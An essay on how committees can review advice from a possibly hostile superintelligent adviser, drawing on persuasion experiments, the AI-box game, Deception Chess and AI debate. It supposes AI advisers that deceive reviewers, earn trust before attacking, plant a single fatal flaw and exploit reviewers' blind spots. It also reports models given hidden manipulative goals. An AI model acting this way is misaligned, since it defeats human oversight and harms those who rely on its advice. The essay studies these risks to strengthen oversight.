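Stopping is hard because a caught attack may look like an honest mistake. Suppose an honest adviser makes a serious error in 1 plan out of 100, and the committee catches 90 per cent of those errors too. A rule of dismissing an adviser after one caught error would remove this one within its first 100 plans about 60 per cent of the time. A ministry that depended on the advice would be under great pressure to accept an apology and carry on, and a hostile adviser would then get its other 49 attempts.

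We can use the same numbers to work out when an attack is worth the risk. Let W be the value to the adviser of keeping its position, and G the value to it of a successful attack. If it loses everything when caught, attacking is worthwhile only if 0.1 × G is greater than W, meaning that success is worth more than ten times as much as keeping its position. An adviser with a secure position and modest aims would behave well, but one that expects people to replace it next month has little to lose and might attack even with a very small chance of success.

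The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because a review that catches 90 per cent of attacks on average may catch every attack of most kinds and none of a few. An adviser that can tell which kinds the committee misses will succeed on its first attempt, whereas one that can't still has a 10 per cent chance.

### What the adviser has to get right

So the adviser needs to know its reviewers well, and they can make this difficult by bringing in a specialist it has never dealt with, or by waiting until the advice arrives and then choosing tests at random. If a committee always asks the same questions in the same order, an adviser that has watched it a hundred times may know its blind spots better than its members do.

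The adviser also has to predict what will happen after people approve its advice, because the harm must still occur as others change their plans and invent things. If a scheme depends on ten later events, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, it has only about an 11 per cent chance of working. This protects people mainly against elaborate schemes, because a simple one, such as a protein that slowly damages the heart, depends on almost nothing else happening.

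A hostile adviser must stay credible until it attacks. Its plans have to be good enough for the committee to want them, and any claims that are easy to check have to be true. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the risk of being caught should push an oracle towards behaviour that suits people. A hostile adviser that never found an attack it was confident would work might go on giving good advice indefinitely.

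Finally, the system must have a motive. The MIRI essay argues that it would have one, because a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. This is a serious argument about a system that pursues long-range goals in the world, but it is much weaker for one that answers questions and is indifferent to what happens afterwards. The argument does not establish which kind developers will end up with.

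The motive could also come from a person. In the loan example, the company that sold the model wants to make money from people who need a loan, while the model has no aims. An adviser with no aims of its own could likewise deliver trojan advice for whoever had tampered with it.

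## Can the wording of advice defeat its reader's judgement?

A hostile adviser can hide the harm in a plan, or word its advice to change how the reviewer judges the plan. Suppose two committees assess the same cancer protein. The first receives a page of data and rates the benefit at 3. The second receives the same data with a confident explanation, forty supporting facts and a reminder that patients are dying while it deliberates, and rates the benefit at 7. If approval requires a benefit of at least 5, only the second committee approves the protein.

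In the earlier notation, the reviewer's estimate V̂(a) becomes V̂(a, m), where m is the wording. The adviser can now search for a persuasive message as well as a plausible plan. A message can also change what reviewers want, so they lower the threshold t, or change what they notice, so they never run the test that would have exposed a flaw. Some messages do harm without a harmful plan, for example by persuading the ministry to dismiss its toxicologists.

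### Predictable errors and poorly understood minds

Yudkowsky argues in claim 20 of the MIRI essay that people who rate a system's output make regular, predictable errors. Suppose reviewers give an extra point to any proposal that contains a precise statistic, relevant or not. A system that learns to predict their ratings will be most accurate if it accounts for this bias, and it can then win approval by including precise statistics in its proposals.

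There is good evidence that the wording of advice can defeat its reader's judgement. After training, Wen and colleagues' models produced wrong answers that people accepted more often. Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly maximised people's ratings would kill them. His conclusion depends on how powerful the system is and whether anything limits its search.

In the second half of claim 36, Yudkowsky argues that people know little about their own minds. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, because people understand that game completely. Yudkowsky thinks people understand the human mind far less well, and he gives optical illusions, hypnosis and mania as examples. A reader might therefore see every word of a manipulative message and still not understand why it worked. He concludes that people can confine only relatively weak AI systems,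 because human operators "are not secure systems".

People can protect themselves against a weakness they know about. For example, someone who knows that the two lines in a famous illusion are equal will still see them as unequal, but can measure them with a ruler. People can't protect themselves this way against weaknesses that nobody has discovered. However, none of Yudkowsky's examples is a text that makes an unwilling reader approve a plan. Hypnosis usually needs a cooperative subject, and nobody knows how to cause mania with a paragraph. His argument is a good reason to be unsure how powerful persuasion could be, but it gives no estimate.

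### Two hours with a gatekeeper

Yudkowsky also tried to test whether a person could be talked into releasing an AI. In his "AI box" game, one player plays a confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They exchange typed messages for two hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The AI player may not use real bribes or threats, the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out.

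Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he failed to get out. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, an online summary, the AI player won three of five games. Other people have since played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage claimed that winning as the AI was much easier than most people assume, and reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper.

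These games show that a person's determination to refuse is not a reliable safeguard, even against a human opponent who can only use text, but they show little else. The players in the original games agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody can study what worked. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. A gatekeeper also knows that no real AI will escape, and may give in because the story is interesting.

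The AI-box game is a poor model of review in that it makes refusal too easy and careful thought too hard. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account by someone who played the AI and lost, said he would decide in advance to refuse every offer and then be bored for two hours. That would win the game, but a committee that refused everything would get no use from its adviser. Another commenter said he would often respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and consulting other intelligent people, which the game doesn't allow.

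### AI against expert persuaders

Controlled experiments provide better evidence. The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people online. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

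The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a strong reason to try hard. Many later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

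| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

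The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

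So people responded to a large number of apparent facts without being able to tell which ones were true. Yudkowsky describes this kind of regular error in claim 20, and it is less mysterious than the influences he imagines in claim 36. A committee also has time to correct it. If checking a claim took an hour, one person could check all 37 in a working week.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

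Checking is harder when the reader knows little about the subject. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

About 65 per cent of the time, people said they had based their rating on the explanation. In those cases their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to be statistically significant. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

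This comparison makes people look more gullible than they were. People explained the basis for their rating after they had seen the answer, and someone who had spotted a mistake would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge. The first group would then contain mostly the mistakes people had missed. Across all the answers, correct ones scored about 0.37 points higher than incorrect ones. Trust was also moderate throughout, since 4 is the middle of the scale, and rating an answer is not the same as deciding to act on it.

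On easy questions, wrong answers scored well below right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they scored slightly higher. In biology and medicine, wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. The participants were not doctors or lawyers, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might respond differently. But even a professional may have little relevant knowledge for judging advice from a superintelligent system.

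The study also found that wrong answers were most convincing when the explanation had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. Reviewers who look for signs of pressure may therefore miss the most convincing wrong answers, which read like ordinary expert reports.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

A rise in trust or agreement might not affect what people choose. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had one with secret instructions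 to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had one with the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the secretly instructed assistant and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. Both differences have an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, but the reported effect size fits 28.3 per cent.

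The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the assistant that had no list. In the financial decisions, 29 per cent of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent of those whose assistant did not. So the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

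The participants had nothing at stake in these choices, and the products had no brand names or reputations to check. In a much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and offered them small sums of real money. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They either read cards that favoured one side or talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. In some conversations the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques.

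The model was far more effective than the cards in finance, less so in public policy, and least effective in health. In one version of the health task, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. These results are somewhat reassuring for the health committee, but Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it repetitive on medical subjects, so an adviser without that training might be more effective.

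In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to and 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal. But telling it to manipulate people made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds about a policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to judge whether a message is dangerous.

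### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

The effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This matters if people can reverse their decisions later. But if the ministry approves the cancer protein while the effect is strong, its members' later doubts won't help patients who have already taken it.

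The stakes in these experiments were also low. People gave up at most a few pounds, and nobody had to defend their decision to colleagues or a court. A reviewer with a professional reputation to lose should be more careful, and a group can divide up the checking. But none of these studies tested a trained committee with months to work, so we can only guess how much better it would do. Experiments in which chess players receive advice from dishonest experts test the reviewer's task more directly.

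Adding claims probably makes advice more persuasive only up to a point. In the comparison with debaters, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and tripling them from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would require about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation, which is more than most readers could take in.

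A superintelligent adviser might not need so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that more claims give each person a better chance of meeting the argument they find most convincing. If so, an adviser that could predict this argument could present it first, and the limit on reading speed would not matter. The study's data cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as people treating a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

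A superintelligent adviser could use the same methods as present systems. Their results therefore show roughly the least it could do to similar readers under similar conditions, but not how much more it could do. The AI's four-point lead over coached debaters doesn't establish a trend towards total control of the reader, and the best current chatbots may not have found the most persuasive message a person could receive.

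### Waiting, adding readers and rewording

The simplest protection is delay. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research in which people with more time could verify an AI's suggestions, while people with tight deadlines tended to follow them. A committee should therefore be suspicious of any advice that requires an immediate answer. Waiting also lets some of the persuasion wear off, but perhaps slowly. If the AI's effect in the debating study shrank at a constant rate over ten months, more than half of it would remain after the health committee's three months, though it may fade faster at first. The committee gains more from the delay by testing the advice than by rereading the adviser's message.

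Several readers give more protection if they make different mistakes. Suppose a message misleads 60 per cent of readers. If their errors are independent, it will mislead all of a group of five only about 8 per cent of the time, so requiring unanimous approval would stop most such messages. But suppose half of the adviser's messages mislead everyone by exploiting a shared weakness, and the other half mislead each reader with a probability of 20 per cent. Each reader is still misled 60 per cent of the time, but all five are now misled together about half the time.

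Choosing readers of different ages or political views may not be enough to prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by such characteristics, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of them. Choosing readers with different expertise is more promising, because people who relied on their own knowledge were much better at recognising wrong answers. The readers should also write down their verdicts before they talk to one another. Otherwise the first person the adviser convinces can pass its arguments on to the rest.

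Requiring unanimous approval increases the share of good advice that is rejected. If each of five readers independently rejects 10 per cent of good advice, the group will reject 41 per cent of it.

The third protection is to have someone rewrite the advice in plain language before the committee reads it. None of these studies tested this, but the shortened AI messages in the debating study come close. Shorter, slower messages usefully reduced the AI's effect, by about 4 points out of 14, though it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average.

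Rewording would remove flattery, urgency and emotional appeals, which seem to be among the less effective techniques, but it would leave the neutral tone and impressive statistics that people trusted most. Fan and colleagues propose a stronger measure, in which a separate system looks up every number and citation and labels the ones it can't verify. They have not tested it, but it addresses the main weakness seen in these experiments, that readers could not tell true claims from false ones.

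Somebody still has to read the original to rewrite it, and the adviser could aim its message at that person. The committee can reduce this risk by giving the rewriter no say in the decision and having a second person compare the two versions. But even a perfect paraphrase keeps the adviser's choice of facts. If the original mentions only the cancer protein's two successful trials, the paraphrase will also leave out the 38 failures.

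## How often do people catch bad advice from an adviser who knows more?

Researchers need to measure how much good advice a reviewer accepts as well as how much bad advice the reviewer catches, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch all the bad advice. Most participants in the persuasion studies had no particular reason to think the adviser was working against them, so a committee that suspects its adviser might do better. Researchers can test this with chess, because programs already play far better than any human and everyone can see who won.

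### A plan to train treacherous chess advisers

James Miller and three colleagues proposed training two kinds of chess oracle in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. A friendly oracle would be trained to help the player it advised win, and an anti-aligned one to make that player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one they had. Miller and his colleagues wanted the anti-aligned oracle to be likely enough that ignoring the advice would be better than always following it, because otherwise the player would not need to judge the advice.

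Suppose that a player wins half of their games alone, 70 per cent when they obey a friendly oracle and 10 per cent when they obey a hostile one. If p is the chance that the oracle is friendly, blind obedience is worthwhile only when

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.5,

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Below that, the player can profit from the oracle only by telling its good suggestions from its bad ones.

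The proposal begins with AI programs in every role, so that millions of games can be played, and adds human players later. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the player was following the advice. The most important result would be the share of friendly oracles below which players do best to ignore the advice altogether. A threshold of 20 per cent would be better news than one of 40 per cent.

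A hostile chess oracle would have a difficult job, because it would need to recommend moves that look good to a human but turn out badly several moves later. That requires understanding people as well as chess. If the player noticed the trap in time, the oracle would lose its influence. If it recommended strong moves to win trust, the player might reach a position good enough to win without more help. A friendly oracle would also have trouble convincing the player, because the best moves often look strange to humans and a hostile oracle can make any argument that a friendly one can.

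Miller and his colleagues ran no experiment. They hoped that somebody else would build the oracles.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, after Yudkowsky suggested a test of this kind, a few volunteers tried a simpler version with human advisers. A weak player faced a chess program that was stronger than the player but weaker than the three advisers. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. The player and advisers discussed the moves in an online chat, without help from chess engines, and had three hours for the game.

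The first player had a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were around 1500 to 1600. Under the standard rating formula, someone who is d points weaker than their opponent can expect an average score, between 0 and 1, of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The organiser guessed that the program's true strength was 1200 to 1300. The player could therefore expect to score only about 0.09 alone, compared with about 0.85 for an adviser playing alone, but the player won.

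The player had not worked out whom to trust, even though this looks like a success for review. After the game, the player thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one particular liar was the honest adviser. Both liars had mostly recommended good moves in the first half to earn trust they could use later. At one point the honest adviser suggested an aggressive queen move that would have been a mistake. The liar whom the player trusted warned that the move could get the queen trapped and was probably a plot. The player chose a quieter move instead, which turned out to be the best available.

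Later, the honest adviser wanted to give up a pawn to reach an endgame that looked easy to win. The others found this suspicious, and the player refused. One of the liars had suggested a poor king move that everybody disliked, and he kept suggesting it for some time. He felt unable to withdraw it, because an honest adviser would not change their mind just because two known liars disagreed. The program helped the player by giving away a pawn for nothing.

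The second player was new to chess, and the advisers had ratings of around 1900. He had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one they had suggested. Late in the game, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the novice took the rook immediately. The program then took his queen, and he lost.

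The player who won had trusted a liar. The novice, who lost, said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who recommended the capture was lying, though he may have been less sure when he made the move. He had thought there was only one liar, but when the organiser told him there were two, he correctly named the other with 90 per cent confidence.

One win in two games is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The games also differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and the amount of confusion, so the results don't show that the wider skill gap caused the loss. One reader thought that a beginner who kept misreading the notation would have lost even with three honest advisers. Another replied that people who take advice on a hard problem will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should prevent such mistakes. That is a fair reason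 to leave confusion in the experiment, but measuring how much harm the lying did would require a comparison game in which all the advisers were honest.

The organiser ran only two games. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports a larger experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and then move their armies. Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of the 872 sets of moves an AI adviser suggested and 6.3 per cent of the 1,413 messages it suggested they send to other players. Veterans accepted less of both. People are evidently willing to refuse advice in a game, but this adviser was always trying to help, so the refusals don't show whether the players could have recognised bad advice.

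### Why a weaker player cannot follow the argument

The wider skill gap did change how the advisers argued. In the first game they could discuss specific sequences of moves, but in the second the novice could rarely follow more than a move or two, so the advisers argued from general strategic ideas. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify a suggestion. Almost any bad chess move can be defended with a sound principle, such as attacking while the opponent is disorganised, and the novice could not tell when the principle applied.

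A model by Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, helps to explain how quickly a weaker player loses the thread. When a player compares the two best moves in a position, the model gives the chance of picking the better one as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Here Δ is the difference in value between the two moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ describes how small a difference the player can notice. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners.

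Suppose an adviser's argument depends on eight chess moves, four by each side, and the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative each time. A beginner has a 62 per cent chance of getting each move right, but only about a 2 per cent chance of getting all eight right. An intermediate player's chance of getting all eight right is about 8 per cent, and an expert's is about 95 per cent.

Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from a world rapid chess championship and concluded that the sequences chess engines recommend are often too complex for anyone but experts. He did not test this on people, and his values for Δ₀ are rough estimates from earlier research. A player with an adviser also has an easier task than the model assumes, because the adviser names each move. But to check the adviser's argument, the player still has to decide whether the opponent has a better reply at each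 step, which requires the same ability to compare moves.

The cancer committee could face this problem if the case for the protein rested on eight steps of unfamiliar biochemistry. Even if the adviser named every step, the members might be unable to tell whether something else could happen at step three. An honest adviser might then fall back on general claims, such as that proteins of this family are usually safe, but a hostile adviser could make the same claims.

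### Following advice without trusting it

Like the novice chess player, several people in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) acted on advice from a source they apparently distrusted, in their case a chatbot. The researchers asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a laptop for working from home. The participants believed they were testing a new cybersecurity assistant. It gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks, and then the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice.

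Depending on the task, the second version recommended a password of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, opening two risky network ports, leaving the drive unencrypted, or turning off the automatic screen lock. Each participant received bad advice on two of these five topics.

Eight people followed all of the bad advice, and four followed some of it. These counts imply that people completed 20 of the 30 tasks by following bad advice, but the figure elsewhere in the study is 16. Either way, the bad advice succeeded more than half the time.

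Many participants noticed that something was wrong. Participants trusted the sound chatbot in 34 of the 42 tasks with a recorded verdict, and the compromised one in only 11 of 28. But most of those who distrusted it still followed at least one of its bad recommendations, and some said they did not know what else to do. One participant, who disliked AI and said a chatbot could not be trusted with this job, opened the risky ports anyway. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, and then made a password from the names of a friend and a pet.

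The set-up encouraged this, because participants had no internet access and were instructed to ask the chatbot. A health committee can instead refuse the protein and leave patients on their existing treatment. It can make refusal easier by deciding in advance what it will do if it has doubts it cannot prove.

Prior knowledge made a large difference, although the numbers are tiny. Five of the six people who received the bad advice on screen locks distrusted it, because the risk of leaving a computer unlocked is obvious. Only two of six distrusted the chatbot that told them to run several antivirus programs, since extra protection sounds sensible. People also judged the chatbot by whether its directions through the Windows menus worked. Those directions were usually accurate, so they raised people's trust in a chatbot whose security advice was harmful. A hostile adviser could exploit this habit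 by getting every easily checked detail right.

### Errors that experts miss

Even expert reviewers for journals can miss most of the major errors in a paper. In a trial that Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, the medical journal *BMJ* sent 607 of its reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, but it made little difference, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

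Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test in 1998. About 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal assessed a paper on an invented drug trial, and 68 per cent of them did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

A reviewer can reject a paper without finding every error in it. If a reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of spotting each major error, and the chances are independent, they will find at least one error in a paper with nine about 95 per cent of the time. But if the paper has only one major error, they will miss it 71 per cent of the time, and three independent reviewers will all miss it 36 per cent of the time. A hostile adviser would therefore do better to plant one fatal flaw in an otherwise excellent plan than to plant several.

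These reviewers were busy and had no reason to suspect sabotage, and a committee with three months would probably find more errors. But the planted errors were ordinary mistakes that the reviewers were trained to recognise. A superintelligent adviser could choose a flaw that nobody on the committee had ever learned about.

### Review at work in 2026

Some recent evidence comes from people reviewing real AI output. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' attempt as a conference reviewer would.

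Both rejected the agents' work. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had handled all the engineering, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up too soon and drawn sweeping negative conclusions. One author objected that the agents had tried a few signals from inside a model, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

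This is good evidence that experts can recognise weak research even when it comes with working code and a complete manuscript. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew much more about them than an ordinary reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conference review is far less reliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

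But the experiment does not measure resistance to a hostile adviser. The agents were not trying to get a false result accepted, and the researchers found no significant sign that they had hidden or misrepresented their data. The graders also understood the questions better than the agents did. Since both papers were poor, a grader who rejected everything would have scored just as well. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

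Most workplaces cannot have an expert spend months checking every piece of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

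Human review did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes that the company adopted | 91% | 85% |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total output of changes more than tripled, because the number of developers also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, there were about 310 by the end. Of these, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, or roughly ninefold.

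Meanwhile, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Human reviewers also seemed to stay engaged. Changes written with AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than similar changes by the same developer, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to adoption. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects and problems that build up slowly.

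Reversals are also a poor measure of sabotage. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices that it has done harm, so a hidden function that had not yet done anything would not affect the figures. The study contains no known attempts at sabotage, and if there were none, the figures would be the same whether or not the reviewers could have caught one.

Much of the code written by or with AI in public software projects also has no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the adopted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some developers may have read the code without commenting, but reviewers' skill can't protect against flaws in changes that nobody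 reads.

### What raises detection

More time helps if reviewers can use it. The rook capture that lost the second chess game could be refuted in one move, so even a novice could probably have seen the reply with another minute. An extra minute would have helped him much less with an eight-move argument. The graders in the research experiment had the time and the knowledge to use it, which makes them a better model for the cancer committee than journal reviewers who have only an afternoon.

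Reviewers can also ask an adviser for specific predictions that they can test. The claim that a protein is "well tolerated" gives a committee little to check. If the adviser predicts how much of the protein will remain in the blood after six hours and how much will reach the heart, a laboratory can measure both. One participant in the discussion of the chess games argued that detail usually favours the honest side, because inventing consistent details takes more work than reporting real ones and creates more chances of contradiction. This argument is less reassuring for a superintelligent adviser, which could do the extra work easily, but an invented detail can still conflict with a measurement that the adviser does not control.

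One way to address silent approvals is to require the person who approves a plan to show that they understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and question the people responsible. Those people would have to explain, without help from AI, the design and how it works. If they could not, development of that piece would stop. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

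Nobody has yet shown that such audits catch more bad advice. They would expose a committee member who approved the cancer protein without understanding the case for it, but not a danger that the adviser left out of its explanation.

Feedback on earlier advice helps reviewers learn whom to trust. Suppose 90 per cent of an honest adviser's suggestions turn out well, compared with 70 per cent of a liar's. Each good result multiplies the odds that an adviser is honest by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, and each bad result divides them by 3. If the adviser is lying, about 20 suggestions will typically be enough to cut those odds by a factor of 20. A single game of chess can provide that many suggestions, as long as someone strong enough judges them afterwards.

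The organiser of Deception Chess did not want players to hold practice games before or during the real one, because people cannot first try out a plan for the whole world on another planet. This reasoning is sound for plans that people can carry out only once, but many kinds of advice come in a series. A ministry, for example, can ask an adviser about smaller matters before it asks about a cancer treatment.

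Feedback is much less effective against an adviser that rarely lies. If 10 per cent of an honest adviser's suggestions turn out badly and 11 per cent of a hostile adviser's do, reviewers would need about 5,500 results, instead of 20, to be equally sure that the adviser was hostile.

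## Does it help to have other AI systems examine the advice?

A committee that cannot find the flaw in a plan may still recognise it once somebody points it out. If no human can find the flaw, a second AI system might be able to. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems.

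### How a debate can expose a hidden flaw

Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Suppose the health ministry's adviser recommends the cancer protein, and a second system, the critic, recommends refusing it. The adviser claims the protein is safe because the body breaks it down within six hours. The critic replies that a common diabetes drug blocks the enzyme that breaks it down, so the protein would build up to a poisonous level in patients who take that drug. The adviser answers that a different enzyme breaks the protein down. They now disagree about a single fact, which a laboratory can settle by mixing the protein with that enzyme and seeing whether the protein breaks down.

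The committee did not have to think of the diabetes drug, or learn everything else the two systems know about the protein. If there were ten options for each of six statements, there would be a million possible lines of argument, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues argue that when both sides always choose their strongest statement, the result of that one line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge the moves of two Go professionals can get a good idea of which player is better by watching them play one game.

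The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments. In their first test, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two systems competed to convince it by choosing the pixels. But the debaters could show the judge only real pixels, so the test doesn't show how well debate works when they can present false evidence, such as an untrue statement about a drug.

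### What a limited judge could decide in theory

A reviewer who checks a single adviser's answer can handle questions in NP, where every "yes" has short evidence. Irving and colleagues proved that debate could go much further. Let H be a fast program that stands in for the judge, q the question, and x₁, x₂ and so on the statements. The first debater can always win if

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … with H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

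In other words, it has an opening statement that it can defend against every reply. With perfect debaters and enough statements, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can decide any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with limited memory, however long the calculation takes.

For example, suppose one system states how many primes there are below a billion and gives a separate count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the total but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and the other system points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds a single number is left. The judge has done about 30 additions and checked whether one number is prime, instead of checking a billion.

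*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network of s elementary logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate transcript. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits, or roughly four letters of text.

These results assume that the debaters never miss a winning argument and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect practical AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

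### When nobody can find the mistake

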